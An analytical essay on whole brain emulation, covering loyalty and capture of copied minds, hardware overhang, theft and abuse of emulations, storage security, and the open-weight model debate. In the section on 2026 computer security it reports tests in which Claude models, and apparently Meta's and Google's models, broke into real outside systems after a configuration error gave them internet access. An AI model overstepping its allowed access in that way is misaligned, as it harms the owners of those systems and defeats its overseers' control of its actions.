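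Contracts work less well for the more extreme training experiments. Many emulations might agree to be one of a million trainees, but fewer would agree to an alteration likely to make them mentally ill. Contracts are also weak against secret copying, because a court can't act until someone discovers the extra copy. Superorganisms would keep some advantage in both cases, but neither Shulman nor Hanson estimates its size.

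The objection about scale seems only half right. Brains, firms and nations have never been able to restore their members from a saved state, so their history isn't a very good guide to groups that can. A superorganism could also keep a separate template for each job and test each one for loyalty. Testing a template takes the same effort whether it has ten copies or ten million, so the effort per copy would hardly matter for a common job but could be prohibitive for a rare one.

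How much a ruler loses by putting loyalty ahead of agility may also depend on the job. Instead of modifying anyone, a ruler could look for people who are already unusually obedient, such as the "robot-like" workers Caplan described in his Econlib review (2016). If one person in a thousand is loyal enough, the ruler chooses from 8 million people instead of 8 billion. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of the smaller group would be a little over one standard deviation below the best of the larger one. That gap is tolerable in a censor, but in weapons research it could mean losing to a rival who hired without requiring loyalty.

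Shulman's staffing plan holds up better against Hanson's reply than Shulman's prediction about markets does. Soldiers, police and clerks do common jobs in large numbers, so loyalty tests take the least effort per worker and a single template comes closest to being adequate. A ruler with sole access also has no competitor to outbid him and can tolerate an inefficient staff. Hanson seems to accept part of this, since *The Age of Em* says that strong central rulers will be more feasible among emulations because leaders can run faster than their subjects and put short-lived copies of themselves in positions of trust. If other countries also have emulations, however, the ruler faces a new form of Caplan's dilemma, because a regime that insists on perfect loyalty may fall behind in science.

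Hanson expects all the workers in some range of tasks to be copies of one intensely trained emulation, because that is the efficient way to train them. At the end of his post he concedes that these copies would find it a bit easier to coordinate, which may matter more than he thought. The same reasoning applies to police work, so one person's copies could come to make up a whole police force without anyone planning it. Everyone else's contracts and property would then depend on what that person was willing to do.

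A government could avoid this by hiring from several families. If the tenth-best family of police officers were 5% less productive than the best, spreading the jobs across ten families would lower productivity by less than 5%. If each family independently had an even chance of obeying an illegal order, a force drawn from one family would obey half the time, while all ten families would obey about once in a thousand times. But the benefit wouldn't show in most years, and a city competing hard on costs might be tempted to save money by hiring from only one.

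## When would wide access prevent capture?

Supporters of diffusion hope it would produce many families of emulations, each copied from a different person, and give their owners access to machines to run them on. A city would need both to hire police officers from ten different families. If many groups can make and run copies, it should be much harder for one group to fill every police force and ministry with copies of a single loyal person.

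*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) makes the most direct case for wide access. Peter Eckersley was a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. According to the abstract, emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Eckersley and Sandberg predict less confidently that it may also be safer if laboratories scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. Openness makes emulation safer if owners can secure the computers it runs on, and may make it more dangerous if they can't. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively lean towards thinking that owners can, and so towards open research and open-source code.

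### Why an early start would be slower

The claim about timing depends on how much hardware people already have when the first emulation works. Sandberg (2010) explained why in *Why early singularities are softer*, written after a talk on AI that he gave with Shulman. If hardware is the obstacle, researchers succeed as soon as the largest machine they can afford is large enough, with no capacity left for a second copy. The number of copies then grows only as fast as hardware improves. If the obstacle is missing scientific knowledge, hardware keeps improving in the meantime, and whoever makes the discovery can immediately run many copies, or a few very fast ones. Sandberg calls this surplus a "hardware overhang" and notes that emulation could have one too.

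The table shows how quickly a surplus could build up if hardware costs halved every two years and global spending on hardware stayed the same.

| First emulation | Cost of running it for a year | Emulations all the world's AI chips could run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | $480 million | 800 |
| 2046 | $470,000 | 820,000 |
| 2066 | $460 | 840 million |

The top row uses the earlier estimate of 20,000 chips per emulation and a total of roughly 16 million chips in operation at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. The total comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. (*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* instead estimates 10,000 to 40,000 chips per emulation, which would give 400 to 1,600 emulations.) If costs kept halving for forty years, which they may well not, someone with 1% of the world's chips could run eight copies in 2026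 and 8.4 million in 2066.

This surplus is why Hanson warned in 1994 that delaying emulation would give the first people copied a bigger lead. At 1,000 times human speed, a one-month lead amounts to 83 years of experience. Anyone scanned a month later would compete with workers who had whole careers behind them, and employers would already know they were good. Hanson concluded that speeding up the research would make the transition fairer.

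Emulation may also be unusually likely to arrive suddenly. A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, compared developing it to breaking into a store of another civilisation's technology, where better lockpicks yield nothing until the door opens and everything inside becomes available at once.

### Which piece arrives last

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) tries to estimate the size of the surplus by simulating 100,000 possible futures. For each one, the program randomly chose how much detail an emulation needs, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a curve for future computing power based on past data. It also chose dates for a working scanner and for neuroscience good enough to turn a scan into a running model. Emulation arrives once the scanner, the neuroscience and enough computing power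 within the budget are all available. Of the futures in which it arrives, half have it before 2064 and a quarter before 2053.

Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of cases. In those cases, $1 million buys at most one emulation, and sometimes only a thousandth of one. Sandberg chose $1 million because he thinks emulations start to compete with human workers at about that price. People would also have plenty of warning, since they would see working animal emulations for years before anyone could afford to emulate a human.

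Neuroscience came last in 35% of cases and scanning in 8%. In those cases a million dollars most often buys fewer than 1,000 emulations, but sometimes billions, and in the most extreme cases 10<sup>16</sup>. These extremes occur when brains turn out to be simple and the breakthrough comes late, and Sandberg says it is unclear how plausible they are. A late breakthrough in neuroscience could follow decades in which the field seemed to be making no progress. If scanning comes last, a few brains might supply the templates for many emulations.

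The percentages depend heavily on the model's inputs. When Sandberg used an older set of computing data, neuroscience came last in 51% of cases and hardware in only 32%. He warns that the model mostly combines his own guesses.

More recent estimates suggest that hardware may not be the last obstacle to emulation. Renting 20,000 chips for a year already costs no more than Sandberg's billion-dollar limit, while nobody can scan a whole human brain or turn the scan into a working model. If the simplest model neurons are good enough, a surplus of hardware is already building up. If emulation needs much more detail, hardware could still be the last obstacle.

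This complicates the advice to scan brains early. The benefit of early scanning would presumably come from variety, because if laboratories had scans of hundreds of people before anyone could run one, hundreds of unrelated copy families could start together, and none would have the labour market to itself. But neuroscience would then be the last technology to mature, so the start would also be sudden, with a lot of surplus hardware. The scans would also give little protection if one organisation owned them all, and at tens of billions of dollars per scan, laboratories wouldn't make hundreds.

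### Would a hostile user be easy to spot?

Carboncopies, the foundation that promotes emulation, is more confident than Eckersley and Sandberg. In *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity*, on the foundation's website, Wong (2024) writes that early emulation will be open-source and closely watched by the best people in the field. He adds that anyone planning harm would "light up like a beacon" through their power use and hardware purchases. He makes an exception for people based in the few very large data centres, which he says are constantly monitored.

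The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts those chips' total power use at just over 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts each. An emulation on 20,000 chips would therefore use about 13 megawatts, as much as 11,000 American homes. A hundred copies would need 1.3 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce. An outsider could hardly hide that much demand, so Wong's claim about power is right for the early years.

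But his exception matters, because the owners of the largest data centres are best placed to capture the technology. If a company already uses 2.5 gigawatts, ten copies of a loyal employee would account for about 5% of its power. From outside, the copies would look like any other AI job. The company's own engineers might notice, but they are not independent of it.

Power use would also become less revealing as hardware improved. In Sandberg's model, emulation often needs enormous amounts of electricity if it arrives early, with hardware as the last obstacle, but very little if it arrives late, with neuroscience as the last obstacle. If an emulation needed a thousandth of the power, a thousand copies could run on the 13 megawatts that a single copy would need now. Power use therefore gives the clearest warning when a hostile user could run only a few copies.

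Wong doesn't explain what would keep the early work open. Eon has already kept part of its fly model secret, and the owner of a human scan would have much more to protect. Wong also expects a hostile emulation to get bored with its plan over hundreds of years, but an owner could prevent this by restarting it from the same saved state every morning.

### Free software on one firm's machines

Suppose that anyone can download the software and a thousand different templates, but one firm owns all the machines that can run them. In the earlier example, where a day's work sold for 100 − *N* dollars and a copy cost $10 a day to run, people would now rent machines at some price *r* and add copies until the work only just paid the rent, so *N* = 100 − *r*. The firm's daily profit would be

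(*r* − 10) × (100 − *r*)

which is highest at a rent of $55. There would be 45 copies and the firm would make $2,025 a day, exactly as if it had kept the software secret. Everyone has free access to the software, but the firm gets all the profit.

The firm could also refuse to rent machines to a newspaper, an opposition party or a rival's researchers, while running its own copies at $10 a day. In Open Philanthropy's interview notes, *A conversation with Peter Eckersley* (2015), Eckersley explained why this would matter more than it does with human workers. A billionaire who leads badly usually builds an unsuccessful organisation, however much he spends. Copies of one emulation would share a goal and need less management, so 1,000 times the resources could mean 1,000 times the capacity.

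No firm is in that position today, but ownership of compute is increasingly concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has about 25% of the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* That share would be enough to run roughly 200 of the 800 emulations in the table.

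Firms with the best software don't necessarily own the hardware. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent theirs from cloud companies, as Epoch AI notes in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. Google rents out a large part of its compute, which its own AI laboratory therefore can't use. An owner would have to break contracts to take back rented machines, and the customers would notice.

Outsiders can weaken a dominant owner with a minority of the machines. Suppose the five companies acted as one, and everyone else had enough machines for 26 copies, 29% of the 90 that would run under free competition. The five would earn the most by running 32 more, which would bring the price down to $42 and their combined profit to $1,024 a day, about half of what a sole owner would make. The newspaper could also turn to another supplier. But 26 copies might be little protection against an owner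 who stopped caring about profit and used all its machines to run emulated police.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Hanson (2008), in *Emulations Go Foom*, doubts that any project could get far enough ahead to take over the world. He expects dozens of groups to try once a 1% chance of success costs less than $1 billion, and he expects investors to pour money into the other groups when one succeeds. He can't imagine there being many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thinks the others would be little more than a year behind.

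That limit depends on rivals being able to copy the winner. If 36 groups each had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 30%. If one did, the chance that another had succeeded too would be only about one in six, so rivals would usually need leaks or published work to catch up.

Shulman replied that a year could be long enough. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008) he argues that once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the leader can put millions of them to work on making emulations cheaper, and the only limit is hardware. He describes this with three quantities. *s* is the total number of researcher-years anyone has spent on improving the design, *h* is the leader's hardware, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run:

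d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

More research reduces the hardware each emulation needs, so the same hardware can run more researchers. Shulman doesn't put numbers into the equation, but some invented ones show how much the date matters. Suppose the first emulation took 10,000 researcher-years to produce, and total research has to quadruple to halve the hardware each emulation needs. After *t* years, a leader who starts with *R* copies will have cut that hardware by a factor of 1 + *Rt*/20,000. The next table assumes the leader has a quarter of the world's hardware.

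| First emulation | Copies the leader can run at first | How much cheaper emulations are after six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 200 | 0.5% |
| 2046 | 205,000 | 6 times |
| 2066 | 210 million | 5,000 times |

In the top row, the lead gives almost no advantage, because 200 emulated engineers are probably fewer than the project's human staff. In the bottom row, the advantage is enormous, although improvements would probably run out before reaching 5,000-fold.

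Suppose that in the 2046 case the original software leaks after six months, and a rival with equal hardware starts work. The rival's emulations at first cost six times as much to run as the leader's. Six months later, they cost less than twice as much, because the leader's improvements are getting harder to find while the rival is still making the easy ones. Hanson expects real improvements to follow this pattern. But if the cost halved with each doubling of research instead of each quadrupling, the rival's emulations would at first cost about 28,000 times as much to run as the leader's, and the rival would never close the gap.

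Speed would give the leader a further advantage. Sandberg suggests that 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten, because some ideas have to wait for others. Copies running 1,000 times faster than people would have 500 years to think in a six-month lead, although experiments and chip factories would still run at ordinary speed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the maximum speedup at roughly fivefold, which would give them two and a half years. Preparing, slicing and scanning a human brain takes months, according to the same paper, so a rival who received the software but no brain scan would start even later.

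The leader could also use its lead time to stop rivals from catching up. Shulman imagines it buying hardware in several countries with money from music and games that its emulations make and sell anonymously, or making private deals with a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who control server farms. Concentrated ownership makes this easier, since the leader would need fewer deals. The leader would also have a reason to act quickly if its lead would soon disappear. Eckersley warned Open Philanthropy that groups of emulations that feared each other might have reason to attack first.

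Hanson objected that being good at making emulations doesn't make a firm better at finding ways to make them cheaper. If it uses an emulated engineer for its own research, it gives up the income from renting her out, and anyone else with money can pay for research too. This is a good argument if the leader rents its engineers to rivals. But Shulman points out that a leader would make more by keeping its monopoly for a while and improving the technology first, and a leader that wanted power would have even less reason to sell.

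### What would have to be in many hands

Wide access is most likely to prevent capture if several independent groups can run large numbers of copies before any one of them gains a decisive lead. To do this, they need software, templates from different people and enough compute of their own, either while hardware is still expensive or within weeks of the first success. Publishing the software six months late would make little difference in the 2026 case, but even a few days' delay might matter in the 2066 case.

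Preventing capture would also require that no single government could control all the owners of the compute. The five companies that own most of it are all American. Shulman doubts that any American or Chinese president who understood emulation would leave it in private hands, and thinks governments would be more likely to let citizens own nuclear missiles. Hanson calls the comparison mistaken, because nuclear weapons are useful only for war, while firms and nations would adopt emulation for the same reason as any other technology that lowers costs. Even if he is right about most governments, a single order from the US government would be enough to put all five companies' compute under its control.

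Hanson also argues that groups able to seize power rarely do. For example, short people could kill all the tall people, but some of their best friends are tall, and they know that another group might be next. Diffusion would strengthen this restraint if it left copies of the same person working for many employers, among people they cared about. The restraint would be much weaker for a thousand copies of one person who had only ever worked in their owner's data centre.

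If someone published only the code in 2046, an owner with a quarter of the world's chips could have 205,000 copies working before anyone else found a brain to scan. Several countries could start within days of the release if they already had scanned brains to use as templates and their own data centres. They would still have to secure their computers, because Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would probably destabilise world politics if computing time were easy to steal.

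## What happens if minds, software and computers can be stolen?

Someone who steals an emulated mind usually copies its file and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not find out for years. The stolen copy can start work immediately and remembers whatever the original knew. If emulations can suffer, the copy is also a victim. The owner can't be sure of recovering every copy, because the thief may have passed the file on.

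Hanson warned in 1994 that if pirates stole a single copy of an emulation, millions of copies might end up tortured into slave labour "in various hidden corners". Torturing an emulation need not leave physical evidence, he noted, so he expected emulations to be somewhat paranoid. Some might insist on physical bodies with skulls that self-destruct when anyone breaks in, and might refuse to travel as data without strong cryptography.

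Hiding millions of emulations would take a lot of hardware. By the earlier estimate, all the world's AI chips could run about 800 emulations in 2026, so a pirate could hardly hide a hundred. By 2066, when running an emulation is projected to cost $460 a year, a gang could run a thousand copies for $460,000 a year.

### What a thief could do with a copy

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson says most emulations would fear theft because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. Low wages would make slavery less profitable. But a pirate who stole computing time as well as the template would keep the full $10 a day that each copy earns in the earlier example, or $10,000 a day from a thousand copies.

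Low wages don't protect secrets either. *Secure homes for digital people*, an essay on protecting emulations with cryptography, describes an attacker who saves a snapshot of someone and tries a billion different inputs until one gets the desired response. Suppose a thief has a copy of a bank's head of security and wants a password from her. Each ten-minute conversation starts from the same saved state and has one chance in 1,000 of working. She can't become suspicious of the repeated questions, because she never remembers the earlier attempts. The chance that at least one of 3,000 attempts works is

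1 − 0.999<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ 95%

Those 500 hours of emulated thought would cost about $27 million at October 2026 rental prices, which an intelligence agency might well pay. The bank can change its passwords once it discovers the theft, but the thieves would still have access to what she knows about her colleagues.

### Five thousand accountants in a warehouse

Suppose police raid a warehouse and find 5,000 stolen copies of the accountant from Nairobi. They can seize the machines, but it is much less clear what they should do with the emulated people on them.

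*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) surveys the moral problems of running such minds. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes Sandberg's argument that if we may not pull the plug on a biological human, we may not do it to the equivalent emulation. His concern was damaged emulations, who might become "patients" who need many resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. Rescued copies would raise the same problem even if healthy. At today's prices, keeping all 5,000 running would cost $2.4 trillion a year. Police could pause them and store the files cheaply, but Gizmodo's article on Sandberg's concerns raises the question of whether an emulation has a right to live in real time.

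Copying the accountant also raises the question of who owns her savings. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg asking whether copies start with equal shares of the original's property. If they do, a thief can ruin her just by copying her, leaving her with 1/5,001 of her savings. Otherwise, each copy leaves the warehouse with nothing, though she remembers earning the money. Sandberg raises the same problem about votes, because anyone who can easily copy people can create extra votes.

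A pirate about to be caught might delete all the stolen copies. Cision's *Can software suffer?*, a press release about Sandberg's paper, includes the question of what happens if we "kill" one version and leave others running. Hanson expects emulations to accept the end of a short-lived copy as a kind of forgetting, but he has in mind copies who agreed to it, and the stolen copies did not. If a court treated the deletion as damage to a duplicate file, pirates would have an easy way to destroy the evidence.

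### Abuse without theft

Preventing theft wouldn't protect an emulation from her lawful owner, who could treat her as badly as a thief could. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that creates an emulation called Emma around 2080 by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she isn't a copy of any one person. The company has safety reasons for much of what it does to her. It erases her memory after undesirable choices, deceives her into thinking she has escaped into the real world, and induces fear until she stops having unwanted thoughts. For office work, it starts her in a state of believing she has just had a holiday. It then sells her services in bulk, with special editions for militaries and totalitarian regimes.

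Bradley and Saad expect mass production because such a mind would take vastly more computing to develop than to run, so its developer could profit by selling its work at scale. They note that copies would also proliferate after open release, but they don't explore how that would differ. One difference is who could improve Emma's treatment. If one company runs every copy, a new law or a board worried about bad publicity could change conditions for all of them at once. After open release, some users would treat her better than the company did and some much worse, and nobody could easily stop those who mistreated her. Those users could also remove any safeguards the company had built into her.

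Abuse is mainly a problem when templates spread without the person's agreement. Publishing the code for running minds doesn't expose any particular person, and some people might agree to let anyone copy them. Hanson expects a few emulations to do so.

In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) considers who should protect emulations from those who run them. He argues that a person is less vulnerable when more independent providers can supply what she needs. In his view, the staff of a single protection agency would be as self-interested as the owners they policed, and anyone who stood to gain from its licences would try to influence it. He suggests that emulations could pay competing protection firms out of their earnings, or choose among governments competing for their taxes. Every abused emulation would be a potential customer, so the firms would have a reason to look for secret laboratories,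 perhaps by monitoring energy use.

This might work for well-paid emulations, but those earning a subsistence wage would have little left to spend on protection. Leaving a bad protector would also be harder than leaving a bad bank, because the emulation has to move her own file and the old firm could keep a copy.

### Three kinds of theft

**Stealing a template** helps someone who already has the software and the hardware to run it. In the early years, that means a government or a very large company, but later it could be almost anyone.

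**Stealing the software** helps a rival that has brain scans and a data centre but can't turn a scan into a working mind. The preprint of Bradley and Saad's paper lists several open brain-simulation platforms, including NEST and The Virtual Brain, so the thief would mostly be after the fitted parameters. This theft doesn't directly hurt any emulation and could break a monopoly, so people who fear capture more than proliferation might welcome it.

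**Stealing computing time** helps someone who has a template and the software but can't afford machines. The owner can at least end this theft by switching the machines off. But if other emulations were running on them, the theft is closer to kidnapping. Sandberg wanted emulations to own their hardware, or at least have legal protection for it, because it is "in a sense their physical bodies" (quoted by Chomanski).

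Stealing minds, software and computers together could be much worse than stealing any one of them. Suppose a stolen emulation of a skilled hacker can take over enough hardware each week to run one more copy of itself, and every new copy does the same. After 20 weeks there would be about a million copies. This can't happen while an emulation needs thousands of closely linked chips, but it might once an emulation can run on an ordinary computer.

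### One store or a thousand

A central agency would keep all the templates in one well-guarded place, which would be a very attractive target for thieves. Under diffusion, the templates would be spread across many smaller stores, each of which would attract less attention but probably be less well guarded.

Suppose a million templates are kept either in a single store or in 1,000 stores of 1,000 templates each. The single store has a 1% chance each year of losing all of them. Each of the 1,000 stores has an independent 2% chance of losing everything it holds. The last column adds a 1% yearly chance that someone finds a flaw in software used by all the stores that opens every store.

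| | One store | 1,000 independent stores | 1,000 stores with shared software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of at least one theft in a year | 1% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Average number of templates stolen a year | 10,000 | 20,000 | 29,800 |
| Chance of losing all the templates in one year | 1% | almost zero | 1% |
| Chance that a given person's template is stolen within 30 years | 26% | 45% | 60% |

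With these numbers, the average person is safer in the single store, though small independent stores are safer if the main fear is that one thief gets everybody. The result depends on the guesses. If the prize attracts better thieves and raises the single store's yearly risk to 3%, each person is safer with the small stores.

The table also assumes that each template is stored in only one place. If the accountant keeps backups in five small stores, her yearly risk rises from 2% to almost 10%. Emulation software is more likely to leak, because every store that runs emulations needs it. With 1,000 holders, it would almost certainly leak within a year. Keeping the software secret is therefore realistic only if very few organisations have it.

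These figures exclude the people in charge of the store, who can use the templates without breaking in. A central agency that is almost impossible to rob could therefore still be captured.

### Could an emulation carry her own lock?

*Secure homes for digital people* proposes a way to protect an emulation even after someone steals her file. The file would be an obfuscated program, meaning one that anyone can run but nobody can read, and it would contain her and a virtual home that she controls.

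At each step, the program checks that nobody has altered her saved state. It decrypts the state with a key hidden inside the program, lets her live through the next moment, then encrypts and signs the new state. A thief who ran the file could not edit her mind or force her to experience a torture chamber. But he could still rewind her, run many copies of her, or stop her permanently.

To prevent copying and rewinding, the essay proposes adding a tamper-resistant chip with a counter that only goes up. The chip signs each new input together with the current number, and the program will not continue without the right signature. A thief who has the file but not the chip cannot run it.

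According to the essay, today's obfuscation would slow an emulation by a factor of about 10 billion, so one second of thought would take 317 years. Obfuscating only a small controller and protecting the rest with methods that need less computation might reduce the slowdown to a factor of two, though the essay describes factors of 10 or 10,000 as quite plausible too.

Even doubling the cost of running an emulation is a serious problem in a subsistence economy. If an unprotected copy costs $10 a day to run and a protected one costs $20, emulations willing to go without protection would undercut the protected ones. The essay expects this kind of protection to remain too expensive for most digital people.

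The emulation also has to trust whoever makes the chips. A manufacturer that secretly kept the keys could run copies of all its customers, so even thousands of independent stores might share one weak point. A thief might instead persuade or trick the emulation into giving up her own code.

### How secure were computers in 2026?

Eckersley and Sandberg's case for openness depends on owners being able to secure the computers that run emulations.

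The best recent evidence for defenders comes from Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Working with a company called Theorem, Anthropic used its AI model Claude to write machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. Claude also found bugs that had escaped notice for years. A proof can cover every possible input up to a set size, whereas an ordinary test checks only some inputs for crashes. Such proofs used to take experts so long that they were impractical for most projects. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

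The proofs described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) cover only 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of the computer. They show that each program finishes without crashing, making a memory error or failing one of its own checks. A human template might be 16 million times larger than the input limit, although a program could read it in pieces. More importantly, a program that never crashes can still send a template to the wrong person.

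Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the general point that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of checking, and they say the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove. Deciding what to prove about emulations would be hard. For a rule such as "Nobody may copy this mind without her permission", engineers would have to define permission for someone whom an attacker can threaten, deceive and rewind.

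Attackers have also benefited from AI. Anthropic says in the same report that most software is full of bugs, which AI can now easily find and exploit. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models access to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta's and Google's models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. None of this tested a system built to store minds securely, but it does suggest that a future thief may not need a team of expert hackers.

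AI also found weaknesses in cryptography. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in an old form of RSA, a widely used system for exchanging keys and signing data. Later that month Anthropic published a model's attack on some of the mathematical problems behind lattice cryptography, which governments are adopting because it should resist quantum computers. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack did not break the US standards but would probably improve. Three companion papers supported the security of some lattice systems.

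These attacks weaken the systems that protect a stored template's key when the key is sent between computers. They wouldn't directly unlock the template itself, because large files normally use a different kind of encryption. Machines also rely on the weakened systems to check the signature that shows a software update is genuine, so a thief who could forge that signature might install a program that copies everyone on the machine.

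### Keeping a secret for forty years

A bank can replace a broken cipher and issue new cards. An emulation can re-encrypt her own files, but not the copy that a thief took years ago. The thief can wait for someone to break the old encryption. If the chance of that is 1% a year, the chance over 40 years is

1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup> ≈ 33%

Two layers of encryption that fail independently would reduce it to about 11%. Her passwords would be useless by then, but she could still work and suffer.

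The vault also has to stay secure for decades. To keep the total risk of theft below 10% over 40 years, the yearly risk must stay below about one in 380, counting software flaws, faulty chips and dishonest staff. Nobody can yet measure the risk for such a system that precisely.

Judging by the evidence in 2026, Eckersley and Sandberg's condition isn't met for something as valuable and long-lived as a human mind, but it could be by the time anyone can emulate one. Machine-checked proofs accumulate as long as programmers don't change the code, whereas a particular attack stops working once everyone installs the fix. This partly supports their optimism about software, but gives much less reason for optimism about the people who hold the keys.

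### Is emulation unsafe in many hands?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that some technologies might be disastrous if they became widely available. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a "black ball" is a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. As an example, he imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear explosion with simple materials. If even a few people wanted mass destruction, and governments could neither stop them reliably nor cooperate well, cities would not survive for long. Bostrom thinks we shouldn't be confident that there are no black balls, though he doesn't claim that there are any.

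At first, a stolen emulation would give one person far less destructive power than a homemade nuclear bomb. Someone with one stolen template and enough hardware for three copies would have only three skilled helpers. The gap narrows if a copy costs $460 a year, because a single fanatic could then employ a thousand weapons engineers who never quit. Other people would have cheap engineers too, but defending every city may be harder than attacking one.

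Bostrom also describes technologies that tempt powerful actors to strike first. Emulation fits this description better, given Shulman's case of two hostile powers and Eckersley's warning about groups that fear each other. But two well-armed holders are enough to create that danger, so keeping the technology from everyone else would not remove it.

In a third kind of case, many people each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe. Competitive copying wouldn't meet Bostrom's economic threshold for this, because world output would be rising even as pay fell. Mass abuse of stolen copies might meet his population threshold. Fifteen percent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people, and a world with many billions of emulations could have that many victims while its economy boomed. Whether this counts as devastation depends on whether emulations can suffer and how much their suffering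 matters.

Bostrom's main remedies are effective global governance and policing good enough to stop almost anyone from doing what is forbidden. He acknowledges that such powers could also support despotism. For emulation, the police would need to look inside any computer that might hold a stolen mind, including those running lawful emulations. Thieves could then target the inspection system itself, since anyone who broke into it could reach every computer it covers at once.

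## What does the dispute over open-weight AI models show?

Several companies already publish the weights of AI models that do skilled work. Weights are the trained numbers that determine how a model responds, and anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run, copy or alter the model. Other companies keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet, so every request passes through machines they control. An open-weight model is the closest existing thing to a published template. Researchers and governments have argued for years about whether releasing one is wise.

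### The arguments of 2023 and 2024

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that developers should, at least at first, withhold the weights of some powerful models that were likely to appear soon. Developers can't undo a release, and skilled users can strip out a model's safeguards or train it to do something dangerous. If the developer finds a flaw and publishes a fix, people who want to exploit the flaw won't install it. With ordinary open-source software, publication usually helps defenders more than attackers. Seger and colleagues expected this to change for powerful AI models, whose flaws take longer to study and are harder to fix.

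They thought developers could get many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as releasing a model in stages, giving vetted researchers deeper access, or paying the public to report flaws. These substitutes have limits. When OpenAI offered rewards for reports on ChatGPT, it received more than 1,500, but these seemed to reveal few problems that its own testers had missed. A company that decides which researchers get access may also favour friendly ones.

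The next year, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what people can already do with closed models or older tools. An open model that accurately describes a dangerous virus, for example, adds little risk if the same description is on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven misuse studies they examined had not made the full comparison. In their own provisional analysis, open models added little risk in the search for security holes, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use AI too. Open models added considerable risk in fake sexual images, because people could adapt an open image model to depict a specific person and run it on a phone.

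In July 2024, the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024) welcomed open weights as a way to bring AI tools to small companies, researchers and nonprofits. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considers restricting open weights, monitoring them, or simply promoting openness, and advises against restriction. NTIA found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify limits, but wanted the government to be able to impose them later. In the meantime, officials were to track how long new abilities took to reach open models, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

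These judgements are now dated. Kapoor and colleagues were writing about models such as Llama 2, and their low estimate of the risk from security holes assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers and that stronger models wouldn't change the balance much.

Judging each release by its marginal risk can also understate the combined effect of many releases. If each new open model raised the yearly chance of some disaster by a tenth of its previous level, no single release would look alarming, but after 20 releases the chance would be 6.7 times what it was at the start.

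### How far open models trail in 2026

The strongest open models now come from China. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* names Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best of them at cybersecurity in October 2026. Its rivals include Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's famous R1 model in early 2025, but they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic, which sells closed models, more than $65 billion a year in revenue.

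*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports tests of AI models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On one network, which required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older.

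Other measurements give different gaps. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models do worse when the questions are secret. One likely reason is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to the tests they can see.

| Who measured | When | What they tested | How far open models trailed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | general ability | about 3 months |
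| Epoch AI | May 2026 | general ability | 4 months |
| AISI | 2025 | cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | mid-2026 | cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | public benchmarks | roughly 4 to 6 months |
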